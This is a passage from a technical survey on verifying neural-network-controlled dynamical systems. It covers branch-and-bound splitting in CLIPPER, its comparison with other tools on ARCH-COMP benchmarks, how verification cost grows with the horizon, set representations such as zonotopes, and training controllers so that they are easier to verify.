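The two neurons from the semidefinite example, z1 = ReLU(a + b) and z2 = ReLU(a − b) with a and b between −1 and 1, show how this works. The true maximum of z1 + z2 is 2, but relaxing each neuron separately with a triangle gives an upper bound of 3, and the semidefinite relaxation gives 2.41. The verifier first splits on whether the first neuron is active. If it is inactive, z1 is 0, and the triangle for z2 limits the sum to 2. If it is active, z1 equals a + b, but the bound on the sum is still 3, so the verifier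 splits this case again on the second neuron. The sum is 2a if both neurons are active and a + b if only the first is. Neither can exceed 2, so the verifier gets the exact maximum from three cases.

A mixed-integer solver searches over cases similarly, but it solves a linear program for each one. Verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN instead use backward bound propagation, which gives looser bounds in less time. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of cases at once. But each round of splitting can double the number of cases, so the method is practical only if a few well-chosen splits are enough.

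### What the verifier can split

In a single network, the verifier can split the input set or a neuron. An unrolled loop also has intermediate states, such as the pendulum's angle at step 10, and the verifier can split these too. CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues' tool for neural feedback systems, supports all of these splits.

The two-state example shows how much the choice matters. Triangles drawn over the stepwise ranges gave an unrolled lower bound of −1.5 on x1(4), whose true minimum is −1. All of the error came from one neuron at step 2, whose input x1(2) is always 0 but has the stepwise range [−1, 1].

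Splitting on this neuron removes the error. In the active case x2(3) equals x1(2), and in the inactive case it is 0. A backward pass returns −1 for both. Splitting the initial set is less effective. If the verifier treats x1(0) in [0, 0.5] and in [0.5, 1] separately, the stepwise range of x1(2) shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5] in each half. The triangle is then half as high, and the lower bounds are −0.75 and −1.25, so the overall bound is −1.25. Each further halving of the initial set halves the remaining error but doubles the number of cases.

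Fixing a neuron as active or inactive does not always tighten the bound by itself. Suppose the neuron's input is a + b, and in the active case the backward pass has reduced the final quantity to a + b. Its minimum over the square is −2, even though the active case only contains points where a + b is at least 0. The condition cuts the square diagonally, so the verifier cannot express it as a smaller box. β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, adds the condition to the bound with a multiplier β. Since a + b is non-negative in this case,

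a + b ≥ (a + b) − β(a + b)

for any β ≥ 0. With β = 1 the right-hand side is 0, which is the exact minimum. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so β-CROWN can search for good multipliers with gradient steps, as it does for the slopes α.

An intermediate state usually feeds many nodes, so splitting it tightens several relaxations at once. Suppose the pendulum's box at some later step again has θ between 1 and 1.2 and ω between 0 and 0.2, and the verifier splits θ at 1.1. In each half, the largest gap between the sine and its secant falls to about a quarter of its previous size. The input ranges of the controller's neurons also narrow. Before the split, the neuron with pre-activation 2θ − ω − 2 had the range [−0.2, 0.4]. In the upper half its range is [0, 0.4], so it is always active and needs no triangle. In the lower half its range is [−0.2, 0.2], and the height of the triangle falls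 from 0.13 to 0.1. Splitting the neuron instead would have removed this one triangle but left the relaxation of the sine unchanged.

Splitting the initial set can also narrow the range of the angle at step 10, but only indirectly. The two halves may lead to ranges that overlap heavily ten steps later, particularly if the controller steers all trajectories towards the same state.

### Refining the plant's enclosure

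CLIPPER bounds each nonlinear function of the plant with two planes, one below and one above its polyhedral enclosure. For given slopes a, CLIPPER chooses the largest b that keeps the lower plane a·x + b on or below every stored lower value. Between grid points, the enclosure's lower surface is a weighted average of these values, so the plane stays on or below it there too. The planes need no binary variables, but a single plane cannot match a curved surface.

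Splitting the box restores some of the lost precision. In the earlier example, the stored lower values were 0, 0.5 and 2 at the inputs 0, 1 and 2. The line x − 0.5 touches the enclosure at 1 and lies 0.5 below it at 0 and 2. If CLIPPER splits the range at 1, it can use the line 0.5x on the left and 1.5x − 1 on the right, and both match the enclosure exactly. The gain comes entirely from the new slopes, since with the old slope of 1 the offset would still be −0.5 on both sides.

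Akinwande and colleagues prove that refinement with unchanged slopes never loosens the bounds, and that it tightens them whenever an offset improves. But the planes can never be tighter than the stored enclosure, so splitting cannot remove an error that the enclosure contains.

The splits should also follow the grid. If CLIPPER splits a set of states at a value between two grid points, it extends each half outwards to the nearest grid line. The halves then overlap, which is safe because every state in the set still belongs to at least one of them, but the verifier covers some states twice.

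### Separate ranges for each case

After a split, the verifier has to recompute the preliminary ranges, or the bounds may not improve. In the two-state example, if it splits the initial set but keeps the old range [−1, 1] for x1(2), the triangle does not change and the bound for the upper half is still −1.5. Recomputing the range gives [−0.5, 0.5], which improves the bound to −1.25.

Ranges computed before the split remain sound for every case, but ranges computed for one case do not apply to another. If a relaxation of the sine covers only the lower half, with angles from 1 to 1.1, a trajectory that passes through 1.15 at that step may violate it. The resulting bound on later states covers only trajectories that pass through the lower half, so the verifier must check both halves, each with its own relaxations, to prove the property.

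When CLIPPER splits the state at step t, it divides the stepwise box for that step into cells. It runs a new stepwise analysis from each cell, uses the resulting boxes to size the later relaxations, and makes a backward pass over the remaining steps. The property holds if every cell passes the check. For a reach property, splitting can also help when trajectories arrive at different times, because one cell may enter the goal set at step 8 and another at step 9.

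If the backward pass ends at the cell, the cell acts as a new starting set, and any relation between the state variables inside it is lost. Suppose the verifier splits x1(2) at 0 in the two-state example. In the cell with x1(2) between −1 and 0 and x2(2) between 0 and 1, the lowest possible x1(4) is −2. Continuing the pass to the initial set gives −1, because the equations then give x1(2) = 0. Small cells limit this loss, just as the grid cells do in Cai and colleagues' restarts.

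### Choosing the next split

CLIPPER compares splits of neurons with splits of states by using one backward pass to compute the gradient of the bound with respect to each node. It then splits the node with the largest gradient, at the midpoint of its range or the nearest grid line.

The rule requires little computation, but a large gradient does not guarantee a useful split. In the two-state example, the backward pass for x1(4) goes through the expression 0.5 x1(2) − x2(2) − 0.5. The gradient is −1 for x2(2) and 0.5 for x1(2), so the rule ranks x2(2) higher. But splitting x2(2) would not tighten the loose triangle, which depends on x1(2). Some methods for single networks shortlist candidate splits and compute the bounds each would give, which takes longer per decision but leads to better splits. Akinwande and colleagues leave better rules for CLIPPER to future work.

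On the benchmarks below, every split the rule made was on a state rather than a neuron. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the controllers and to the plant, which causes most of the error. The car's controller has 500 neurons, but only seven were unstable during the first stepwise pass. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about how well neuron splits work in an unrolled loop.

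The image-based braking system has a much larger controller, but the rule chose no neuron splits there either. CLIPPER did not resolve most of the undecided cells in 120 hours on a graphics processor. Akinwande and colleagues expect these cells to require neuron splits.

### When CLIPPER unrolls

CLIPPER, like CARV, unrolls only for the steps whose stepwise boxes fail a check. Unlike CARV, it can also divide the problem into cases, and it does so even in the stepwise analysis. At each step, it runs branch and bound on a graph with a single copy of the loop, once for the lower limit of each state variable and once for the upper.

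This design makes it hard to measure the benefit of unrolling from CLIPPER's overall results. The published table does not distinguish the properties that stepwise analysis proved from those that needed the unrolled graph.

### The comparison on the ARCH-COMP benchmarks

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 ARCH-COMP benchmarks, using Euler's method to convert the continuous-time plants to discrete time. They compared CLIPPER with OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, which use mixed-integer programs, and with CORA, immrax and CROWN-Reach, which carry sets forward through the loop. Of these last three, immrax uses interval methods, and CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's bounds on the controller with polynomial approximations of the plant.

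The table gives running times in seconds. A dash means the tool crashed or its sets were too loose, and "n/s" means the tool does not support the instance. An asterisk marks a property that does not hold, and the time shown is for computing the sets.

| Instance | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 111 | – |
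| TORA 1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 | 984 | – |
| TORA 2* | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | n/s | n/s | 0.8 |
| TORA 3* | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | n/s | n/s | 0.7 |
| Car (Unicycle) | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | 3,941 | 16,348 | – |
| Pendulum* | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Airplane* | 14.6 | – | 61.1 | n/s | n/s | – |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | n/s | n/s | 2.4 |
| Quadrotor | – | – | – | n/s | n/s | – |
| Spacecraft docking | – | – | – | n/s | n/s | – |
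| Navigation 1 | 865 | 265 | – | n/s | n/s | – |
| Navigation 2 | 106 | 7.4 | – | n/s | n/s | – |

Akinwande and colleagues count an instance as solved if the tool proves the property or, where the property is false, computes the sets. CLIPPER solved 10 instances, CORA 8, immrax 7, and the other three tools 4 each. CLIPPER's lead over CORA is smaller if we count only proofs. Of the 8 properties that hold, CLIPPER proved 6 and CORA proved 5. OvertPoly, OVERTVerify and immrax proved 3 each, and CROWN-Reach proved 1.

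Much of CLIPPER's advantage over OvertPoly and OVERTVerify comes from the range of controllers it accepts. CLIPPER uses bound propagation, which works with sigmoid and tanh activations as well as ReLUs. The other two tools use mixed-integer encodings that require ReLUs, which rules out seven of the eight instances they do not support. The eighth, the airplane, has a ReLU controller, but its 12 state variables and six control inputs make the encoding too large.

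CLIPPER was also much faster than these two tools. On the car, it took about a fiftieth of OvertPoly's time and a two-hundredth of OVERTVerify's. Some of the speedup may come from hardware, because CLIPPER uses a GPU and the mixed-integer solver runs on a CPU.

CLIPPER's results against CORA are more mixed. CORA was about six times as fast as CLIPPER on the car, three times as fast on the first navigation instance and 14 times as fast on the second. It also computed the smallest final set on six of the ten solved instances, while CLIPPER did so on two, and immrax and CROWN-Reach on one each. CORA's sets can rotate with the motion, while CLIPPER reports boxes, which fit badly when a vehicle changes its heading. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably why CORA did better on the car and the navigation instances, where CLIPPER has to split more often to compensate. They attribute CORA's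 failures on the airplane and attitude control to an abstraction that becomes computationally demanding with many state variables and larger networks.

No tool proved the quadrotor or docking property. The quadrotor has 12 state variables and a horizon of 50 steps. The docking problem has only four state variables, but its starting box is 36 units wide in each position coordinate, and its controller has 512 tanh neurons.

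CROWN-Reach normally analyses continuous-time systems. CORA and immrax already had discrete-time modes, but Akinwande and colleagues had to replace part of CROWN-Reach's source code to run it on the Euler models. The four instances it solved are therefore weak evidence about its performance in continuous time.

The description of TORA 1 gives a time step of 1, but the property would then be false. A cart starting at position 0.65 with velocity −0.65 would be below −2.5 at the third step whatever the controller did, and the property requires it to stay above −2. The OvertPoly paper gives a step of 0.1, which is probably the value used in the runs. The pendulum's property counts as false here, but the OvertPoly paper lists it among the verified instances, with a slightly larger starting box. That paper also describes its times as covering both proofs and refutations, so its pendulum entry may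 be a refutation.

### Two different results for CORA

Akinwande and colleagues concluded in the OvertPoly paper that OvertPoly performed better than CORA, which had failed to prove the TORA property and had crashed on the car. In the later comparison, CORA proved both properties, and did so far faster than OvertPoly.

For the OvertPoly paper, Akinwande and colleagues reported CORA's results with the lowest-precision settings that were enough to prove a property. For the CLIPPER comparison, they used a 2026 version of CORA with the settings from its competition scripts and let it split the initial set repeatedly. They had first run this version with one default configuration for all benchmarks. Switching to the competition settings made its sets smaller but did not change which properties it proved. The two additional proofs are therefore more likely due to the newer version or the splitting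 than to the final change of settings, although no experiment tested these explanations separately.

The extra precision can take more time. CORA's time on cruise control rose from 4.8 seconds in the first comparison to 60.4 seconds in the second. Even in the second comparison, Akinwande and colleagues had to use a less precise setting than the competition script specifies, because CORA crashed with the specified one.

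The second comparison is the better guide to CORA's present performance, and it does not support the earlier claim that OvertPoly outperforms CORA. Of the four instances that both tools support, OvertPoly is faster only on cruise control. This result is unlikely to reflect bias towards the authors' own tools, because it counts against their previous paper.

### Splits at later steps or only at the start

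Akinwande and colleagues ran two versions of CLIPPER to measure the value of splitting intermediate states. One version could split the state at any step, while the other could split only the initial set. Both ran until they had 96 cases.

| System | Splits allowed | Time | Volume of final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Any step | 108 s | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Car | Initial set only | 86 s | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
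| Attitude control | Any step | 2,619 s | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attitude control | Initial set only | 2,272 s | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |

Splitting only the initial set gave a final volume 1.4 times as large on the car and 1.7 times as large on attitude control. Each volume is the product of four widths for the car and six for the attitude system, one per state variable, so the sides of the tighter boxes are only about 8% shorter on average in both systems.

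The experiment shows that the location of the splits matters when the number of cases is the same. But the version with intermediate splits took 25% longer on the car and 15% longer on attitude control. The other version could have examined more cases in that time, so the experiment does not show which is better for a fixed amount of time.

Neither run measures how often intermediate splits make a failed proof succeed. In the main comparison, CLIPPER proved the attitude property in 3.5 seconds, far less than the time needed for 96 cases, so that proof probably required little splitting.

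### Working from both ends of the horizon

Analysing the last few steps backwards is another way to reduce the work. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* divides the horizon into forward steps from the initial set and backward steps from the unsafe or goal set. Both parts use mixed-integer programs and OvertPoly's enclosures, without branch and bound over linear bounds.

For an avoid property, FABRIC computes a backward set that contains every state from which the system might enter the unsafe set within B steps. The system is safe if no forward set up to step F contains an unsafe state and the forward set at step F does not overlap the backward set.

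A reach property instead needs an underapproximation of the backward set, containing only states from which the system is certain to reach the goal. The whole forward set at step F must lie inside it. To find such a set, FABRIC samples states, keeps those that lead to the goal, fits a box among them, and uses forward analysis to check that every state in the box reaches the goal.

The backward computation also needs preliminary ranges for its relaxations, but it has no forward boxes to provide them. It starts with the system's whole operating region, computes a box of possible earlier states, and then repeats the computation with this box as the region. In separate tests with five backward steps, this repetition reduced the volume of the box by a factor of about 3.5 on the car and 200 on the attitude system.

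The table compares running times for retrained controllers of the standard size. Forward analysis needs one run to check both kinds of property, while FABRIC needs two.

| System | Forward only | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s |
| Car | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s |
| Attitude control | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s |

For both properties together, FABRIC took less than half as long as forward analysis on the car, but almost twice as long on the attitude system and more than seven times as long on TORA. On the car, it replaced only the last three of 50 steps. This left the forward part with a last block of seven joined steps, whereas OvertPoly had used blocks of ten throughout, and most of the time saved probably comes from shortening that last query. The user has to choose F and B, and the tests always kept at least three quarters of the steps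 in the forward part.

The times for the car may not correspond to successful reach proofs. The forward times nearly match those from OvertPoly's tests of retrained controllers, in which the final sets had volumes between 36 and 54. FABRIC's certified backward sets for the car, computed over five steps, had volumes of at most about 0.03. If the controllers and starting boxes were the same, and the forward set was nearly as large at step 47 as at step 50, it would have been too large to fit inside the backward set.

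## How cost and tightness change with the horizon

A verifier can save time by shortening its longest joined query, as FABRIC probably did on the car. The time saved depends on how fast the work grows with the number of joined steps.

### Growth laws

Let T be the horizon and m the number of ReLUs in the controller. A mixed-integer program that encodes T steps together grows linearly in size with T, but it has up to mT binary variables for the ReLUs, and so up to 2^(mT) cases to search. The pendulum controller has 50 ReLUs, so its program has at most 500 binary variables over 10 steps and 1,250 over 25. Only unstable neurons need binary variables, so if five are unstable at each step, the ten-step program needs 50.

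Computing the set at each of T steps directly from the initial set takes T(T+1)/2 copies of the loop in total. The pendulum's 25 queries contain 325 copies, and 50 queries would contain 1,275. If solving time were proportional to the number of copies, the 25 queries together would take 13 times as long as the last one alone. In the worst case, the last query takes nearly all the time, because the total that Sidrane and Tumova give, 2^m + 2^(2m) + … + 2^(Tm) cases, is barely larger than its last term.

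The time needed to solve linear programs can also grow faster than the number of copies. In Chen and colleagues' first cart-pole test, the unrolled analysis used 4.5 times as many copies as the stepwise one (36 instead of 8) but took 52 times as long.

In backward bound propagation, one pass from step T goes through T copies, so the work grows linearly with T if the verifier already has the preliminary ranges. Recomputing those ranges takes two passes per neuron, and each pass for a neuron in copy t goes through up to t copies. With m neurons per copy, the total is about mT(T+1) traversals of a copy, or 32,500 for the pendulum over 25 steps. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples this number.

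If the verifier builds a new graph for every step and recomputes all ranges each time, the total time grows with the cube of T. Storing the ranges from earlier graphs would avoid this. For full unrolling on the ground robot, Rober and How reported 390 seconds for 40 sets and estimated 864 seconds for all 52. Scaling up the 40-set time gives about 857 seconds under cubic growth and 659 under quadratic growth. The estimate therefore fits cubic growth, though a single extrapolated figure is weak evidence.

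A verifier that restarts every k steps splits a horizon of T steps into T/k queries of k steps each. For a fixed k, the total work grows only linearly with T, and memory use depends on k rather than T. The work still grows quickly with k.

| Computation | Growth | Pendulum, 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise boxes | T copies | 25 copies |
| One joined mixed-integer program | T copies, up to 2^(mT) cases | 25 copies, up to 1,250 binary variables |
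| A joined query for every step | T(T+1)/2 copies | 325 copies |
| One backward pass with given ranges | T traversals | 25 traversals |
| Backward passes for all neuron ranges | mT(T+1) traversals | 32,500 traversals |
| Mixed-integer blocks of k steps | T/k queries, up to 2^(mk) cases each | k = 5: 5 queries, up to 250 binary variables each |
| Backward passes for all ranges in blocks of k steps | mT(k+1) traversals | k = 5: 7,500 traversals |

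The table counts only the binary variables for ReLUs, not those for the sine.

### When joining more steps gains little

Unrolling removes error that stepwise boxes pass from one step to the next. If the loop contracts strongly, this error fades even without unrolling. In one example, a linear loop rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step and multiplies it by a factor r < 1, with both state variables starting between −1 and 1. The smallest axis-aligned box around a square rotated by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square, so each stepwise box is √2 r times as wide as the one before. After ten steps the true set is again a square aligned with the axes, and the unrolled box fits it exactly.

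| r | Stepwise half-width at step 10 | Unrolled half-width at step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.2 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

Unrolling makes the box 32 times narrower in both cases. With r = 0.9, this could easily determine whether a proof succeeds. With r = 0.5, it matters only if there are unsafe states within about 0.03 of the origin in one of the variables. The loop contracts in both cases, but the stepwise boxes shrink only if √2 r is below 1.

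Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove a related result for continuous time. Let e(t) be the largest distance between the edges of the computed box and a true trajectory. Then

e(t) ≤ exp(ct) e(0) + ((exp(ct) − 1)/c) (aN + bD).

Here N is the largest error in the bounds on the network, D is the size of the disturbance, and a and b measure how strongly the plant responds to each. The rate c describes how fast the computed box expands or contracts. If c = −1, the factor on the initial width falls to 0.007 after five time units and the factor on the other errors levels off near 1. If c = 1, both factors grow to about 150 in the same time.

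*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* analyzes a unicycle step by step, using a box to bound the states it can reach at each step. The box at step 23 lies inside the box at step 22, so no trajectory can leave the step-22 box from then on, and the analysis can stop there. But this box is 5.5 units long and the goal region is only 1 unit wide, so the result does not show that the vehicle stays in the goal region.

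Wide preliminary ranges also limit the benefit of unrolling. In the earlier two-state example, where x1 never falls below −1, the stepwise lower bound at step 10 is −9. Unrolling all ten steps with triangles drawn over the stepwise ranges raises this to about −4.07. The stepwise range of x1 at step t is [−(t−1), 1], so the triangle allows the next ReLU to output as much as (x1(t) + t − 1)/t. The unrolled bound therefore eventually falls by about half a unit per step, while the stepwise bound falls by one. With recomputed ranges, the unrolled bound stays at −1.

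Harapanahalli and colleagues' tests on a four-variable vehicle show a similar effect without unrolling. They ran the verifier twice with the same division of the initial set. In one run, neighbouring cells shared network bounds computed over a larger region. In the other, the verifier computed separate bounds for each cell, which reduced the volume of the final set from 1.99 to 0.80 but increased the time from 1.9 to 4.3 seconds.

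Large initial sets cause an error that unrolling cannot remove, because the initial set determines the ranges in the first copy of the loop. If the pendulum's starting box is made five times as wide in both variables, with θ between 0.6 and 1.6 and ω between −0.4 and 0.6, the largest gap between the sine and a single secant grows about 24-fold, from 0.0045 to 0.109. The pre-activation 2θ − ω − 2 now has the range [−1.4, 1.6], and the height of its neuron's triangle at zero rises from 0.13 to 0.75. In a linear loop, the error from lost relations would grow only fivefold.

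Splitting the initial set works better here, at least with few state variables. Restoring the original cell size takes 25 cells for the pendulum, but 15,625 for a system with six state variables. Harapanahalli and colleagues reduce the number of cells by splitting during the run, only where a box is becoming too wide. In the vehicle test with shared network bounds, this reduced the final volume from 1.99 to 1.69 and the time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds.

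New disturbances at each step also limit how much unrolling can tighten the bounds, because part of the growth they cause is growth in the true range of states. If x(t+1) = x(t) + ε(t) and every ε(t) lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the true range of x extends by 1 in each direction over ten steps. Stepwise and unrolled analysis both give this range exactly.

Suppose a new disturbance of up to d is added to each variable at every step of the turning loop. With r = 0.5, the half-width of the stepwise box settles at 3.41d and that of the unrolled box at 2.28d. Unrolling in blocks of two steps is enough to reach 2.28d, because two turns make 90 degrees and align the square with the axes again, and longer blocks cannot improve on this. With r = 0.9, the stepwise boxes grow without limit, while blocks of two steps settle at about 12d. Unrolling can therefore still make the bounds much tighter under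 disturbances if the stepwise boxes do not contract.

### Carrying relations from step to step

A verifier can also preserve relations between state variables without joining steps, by using a set that can express them. The simplest is a zonotope, which contains the points

x = c + Gξ,

where c is the centre and every entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1. The columns of the matrix G are called generators. In the two-state example, the zonotope at step 1 is x1 = x2 = 0.5 + 0.5ξ. Both variables use the same ξ, so the difference x1 − x2 is exactly 0, and all later sets are exact too. This takes one copy of the loop per step.

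But each unstable ReLU and each nonlinear term of the plant adds a generator for its relaxation error. Over 25 steps, the pendulum's zonotope could grow from 2 generators to 1,277. Tools usually limit this growth by enclosing some of the generators in a box, which discards the dependencies those generators encode between state variables.

Zonotopes also lose some information that an unrolled graph keeps. One example is the earlier system with p(t+1) = ReLU(p(t)), q(t+1) = ReLU(p(t)) − p(t) and p(0) between −1 and 1. The usual zonotope relaxation encloses the first ReLU between two parallel lines, which gives p(1) a lower bound of −0.5. The second ReLU then appears unstable, and the computed range for q(2) is [−0.33, 0.5]. Backward propagation on the unrolled graph gives the true value, 0.

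#### Taylor models

A Taylor model writes each state variable as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that bounds the remaining error, so it can represent curved sets. The maximum number of terms in each polynomial depends on the number of state variables and the degree rather than on the horizon. A polynomial of degree 3 has up to 84 terms with six variables and 455 with twelve. As the horizon grows, errors accumulate in the intervals, which do not record relations between variables.

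*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* presents a tool, DiffReach, that keeps mainly the linear terms. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of state variables. To pass a set through a network, DiffReach applies CROWN directly to the linear expression and requires the upper and lower bounds to have the same slopes, so the result is again a linear expression plus an interval. Earlier tools that combined Taylor models with CROWN typically converted the set to a box before each pass through the network, which discarded the relations between variables.

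DiffReach gave slightly looser bounds than CROWN applied jointly to ten steps of a randomly initialised network that predicted the next state, but it was about 100 times as fast. Even with cubic growth, bounding ten steps jointly would take about 39 times the work of bounding them one at a time, so some of the speedup probably comes from the implementation. The planned actions were fixed in advance, so the test provides little evidence about loops with a neural controller.

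Linear terms were enough for some large systems. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, DiffReach covered 100 steps in 0.2 seconds, and its position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. For a robot arm with ten joints, also over 100 steps, the computed ranges for the tip's position were almost twice as wide as the simulated ones. Splitting the initial set into 512 parts reduced the ratio to about 1.5.

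#### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA's curved sets are polynomial zonotopes. They extend ordinary zonotopes by multiplying generators by powers and products of the ξ variables. For example, the pair (ξ, ξ²) describes a piece of a parabola exactly. Multiplication quickly increases the number of terms, since squaring an expression with ten terms can produce 55. CORA limits this growth by merging terms, which loses some relations.

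Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes should do best with smooth plants, small initial sets and long horizons, where a low-degree polynomial describes the motion well. CORA's final sets were the smallest more often than any other tool's in the 2026 tool comparison, which is consistent with this expectation. Many unstable ReLUs make the polynomial fit worse, because each adds an approximation error.

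#### Hybrid zonotopes

Hybrid zonotopes can represent the separate cases of a ReLU. They add generators whose variables must be either −1 or 1, and linear equations that link the variables. In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu use hybrid zonotopes to compute exact reachable sets for linear plants with ReLU controllers, one step at a time.

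Their algorithm splits the set at each unstable neuron, processes the two parts and takes their union. Each union turns b binary generators into 2b + 1, so ten unstable neurons per step can produce 1,023 binary generators after one step and about a million after two. A joined mixed-integer program would need only 20 binary variables for both steps. It describes the same exact set, so the exponential growth comes from the repeated unions.

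Zhang and Xu can simplify the set by letting binary variables take any value between −1 and 1. Relaxing all of them this way gives the convex hull of the reachable set, the tightest convex set that contains it. Their examples cover only one and two steps. On a double integrator, two exact steps took 0.15 seconds. The exact method should be most useful for linear plants with few unstable neurons, especially when the reachable set has separate parts that a convex set would join.

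### Training controllers for longer proofs

The controller's weights also affect how quickly the bounds loosen. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* trains controllers with a penalty on the volume of the stepwise boxes. Two controllers trained with different coefficients on this penalty behaved almost identically in simulation, but the one with the larger coefficient had much tighter bounds.

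With such controllers, stepwise CROWN bounds were enough to prove that a unicycle avoids two obstacles for 24 steps and that a quadrotor model with six state variables does so for 20. Much of the computation moves into training. Training the unicycle controller took 20,000 rounds with 24 new boxes each, or 480,000 box computations in total.

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* presents VSRL, which lengthens the horizon one step at a time during training. VSRL divides the initial set into cells. At each horizon, it computes bounds and trains the controller on cells whose bounds overlap the unsafe set. It also keeps cells that came close to the unsafe set at earlier steps, so that the controller does not become unsafe there again. To save memory, VSRL trains only through the last block of steps before the current horizon. If some starting states still lack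 a proof, it trains additional controllers for them.

| Task | Steps proved for all starting states | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 |
| Vehicle avoiding moving obstacles | 50 | 13 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 |
| 3D quadrotor | 15 | 4 |

These differences can be misleading, because a single unproved cell limits the verified horizon for the whole initial set. In lane following, one of the other methods verified 99.8% of the cells over all 80 steps, but it verified every cell over only seven steps. The other methods also did not train their controllers for tight bounds, and some of these controllers broke the safety limits in simulation, so no verifier could have proved those ones safe.

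VSRL's longer horizon also came with a lower average reward in lane following, 214 compared with 383 for the best of the other methods. On the remaining tasks, its reward was closer to theirs. VSRL needed two controllers for the vehicle and two to four for the 2D quadrotor.

Later work uses similar penalties. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) trains controllers that steer by camera, using bounds on a safety score over K steps. It also penalises differences from an existing controller to preserve that controller's performance.

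DiffReach's training method penalises the total width of the boxes and lengthens the horizon gradually, as VSRL does. It starts with a larger initial set than the final task requires and shrinks it during training. In tests on pushing an object and flying a quadrotor, this gave much tighter sets and only slightly worse predictions and tracking. Long horizons remained difficult in continuous time. With quadrotor runs up to five times longer, 42% produced sets of infinite volume, and splitting reduced this to 24%.

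DiffReach can train the plant model in the same way as the controller. The penalty then favours models that are easy to bound, even if they describe the real plant slightly less accurately.
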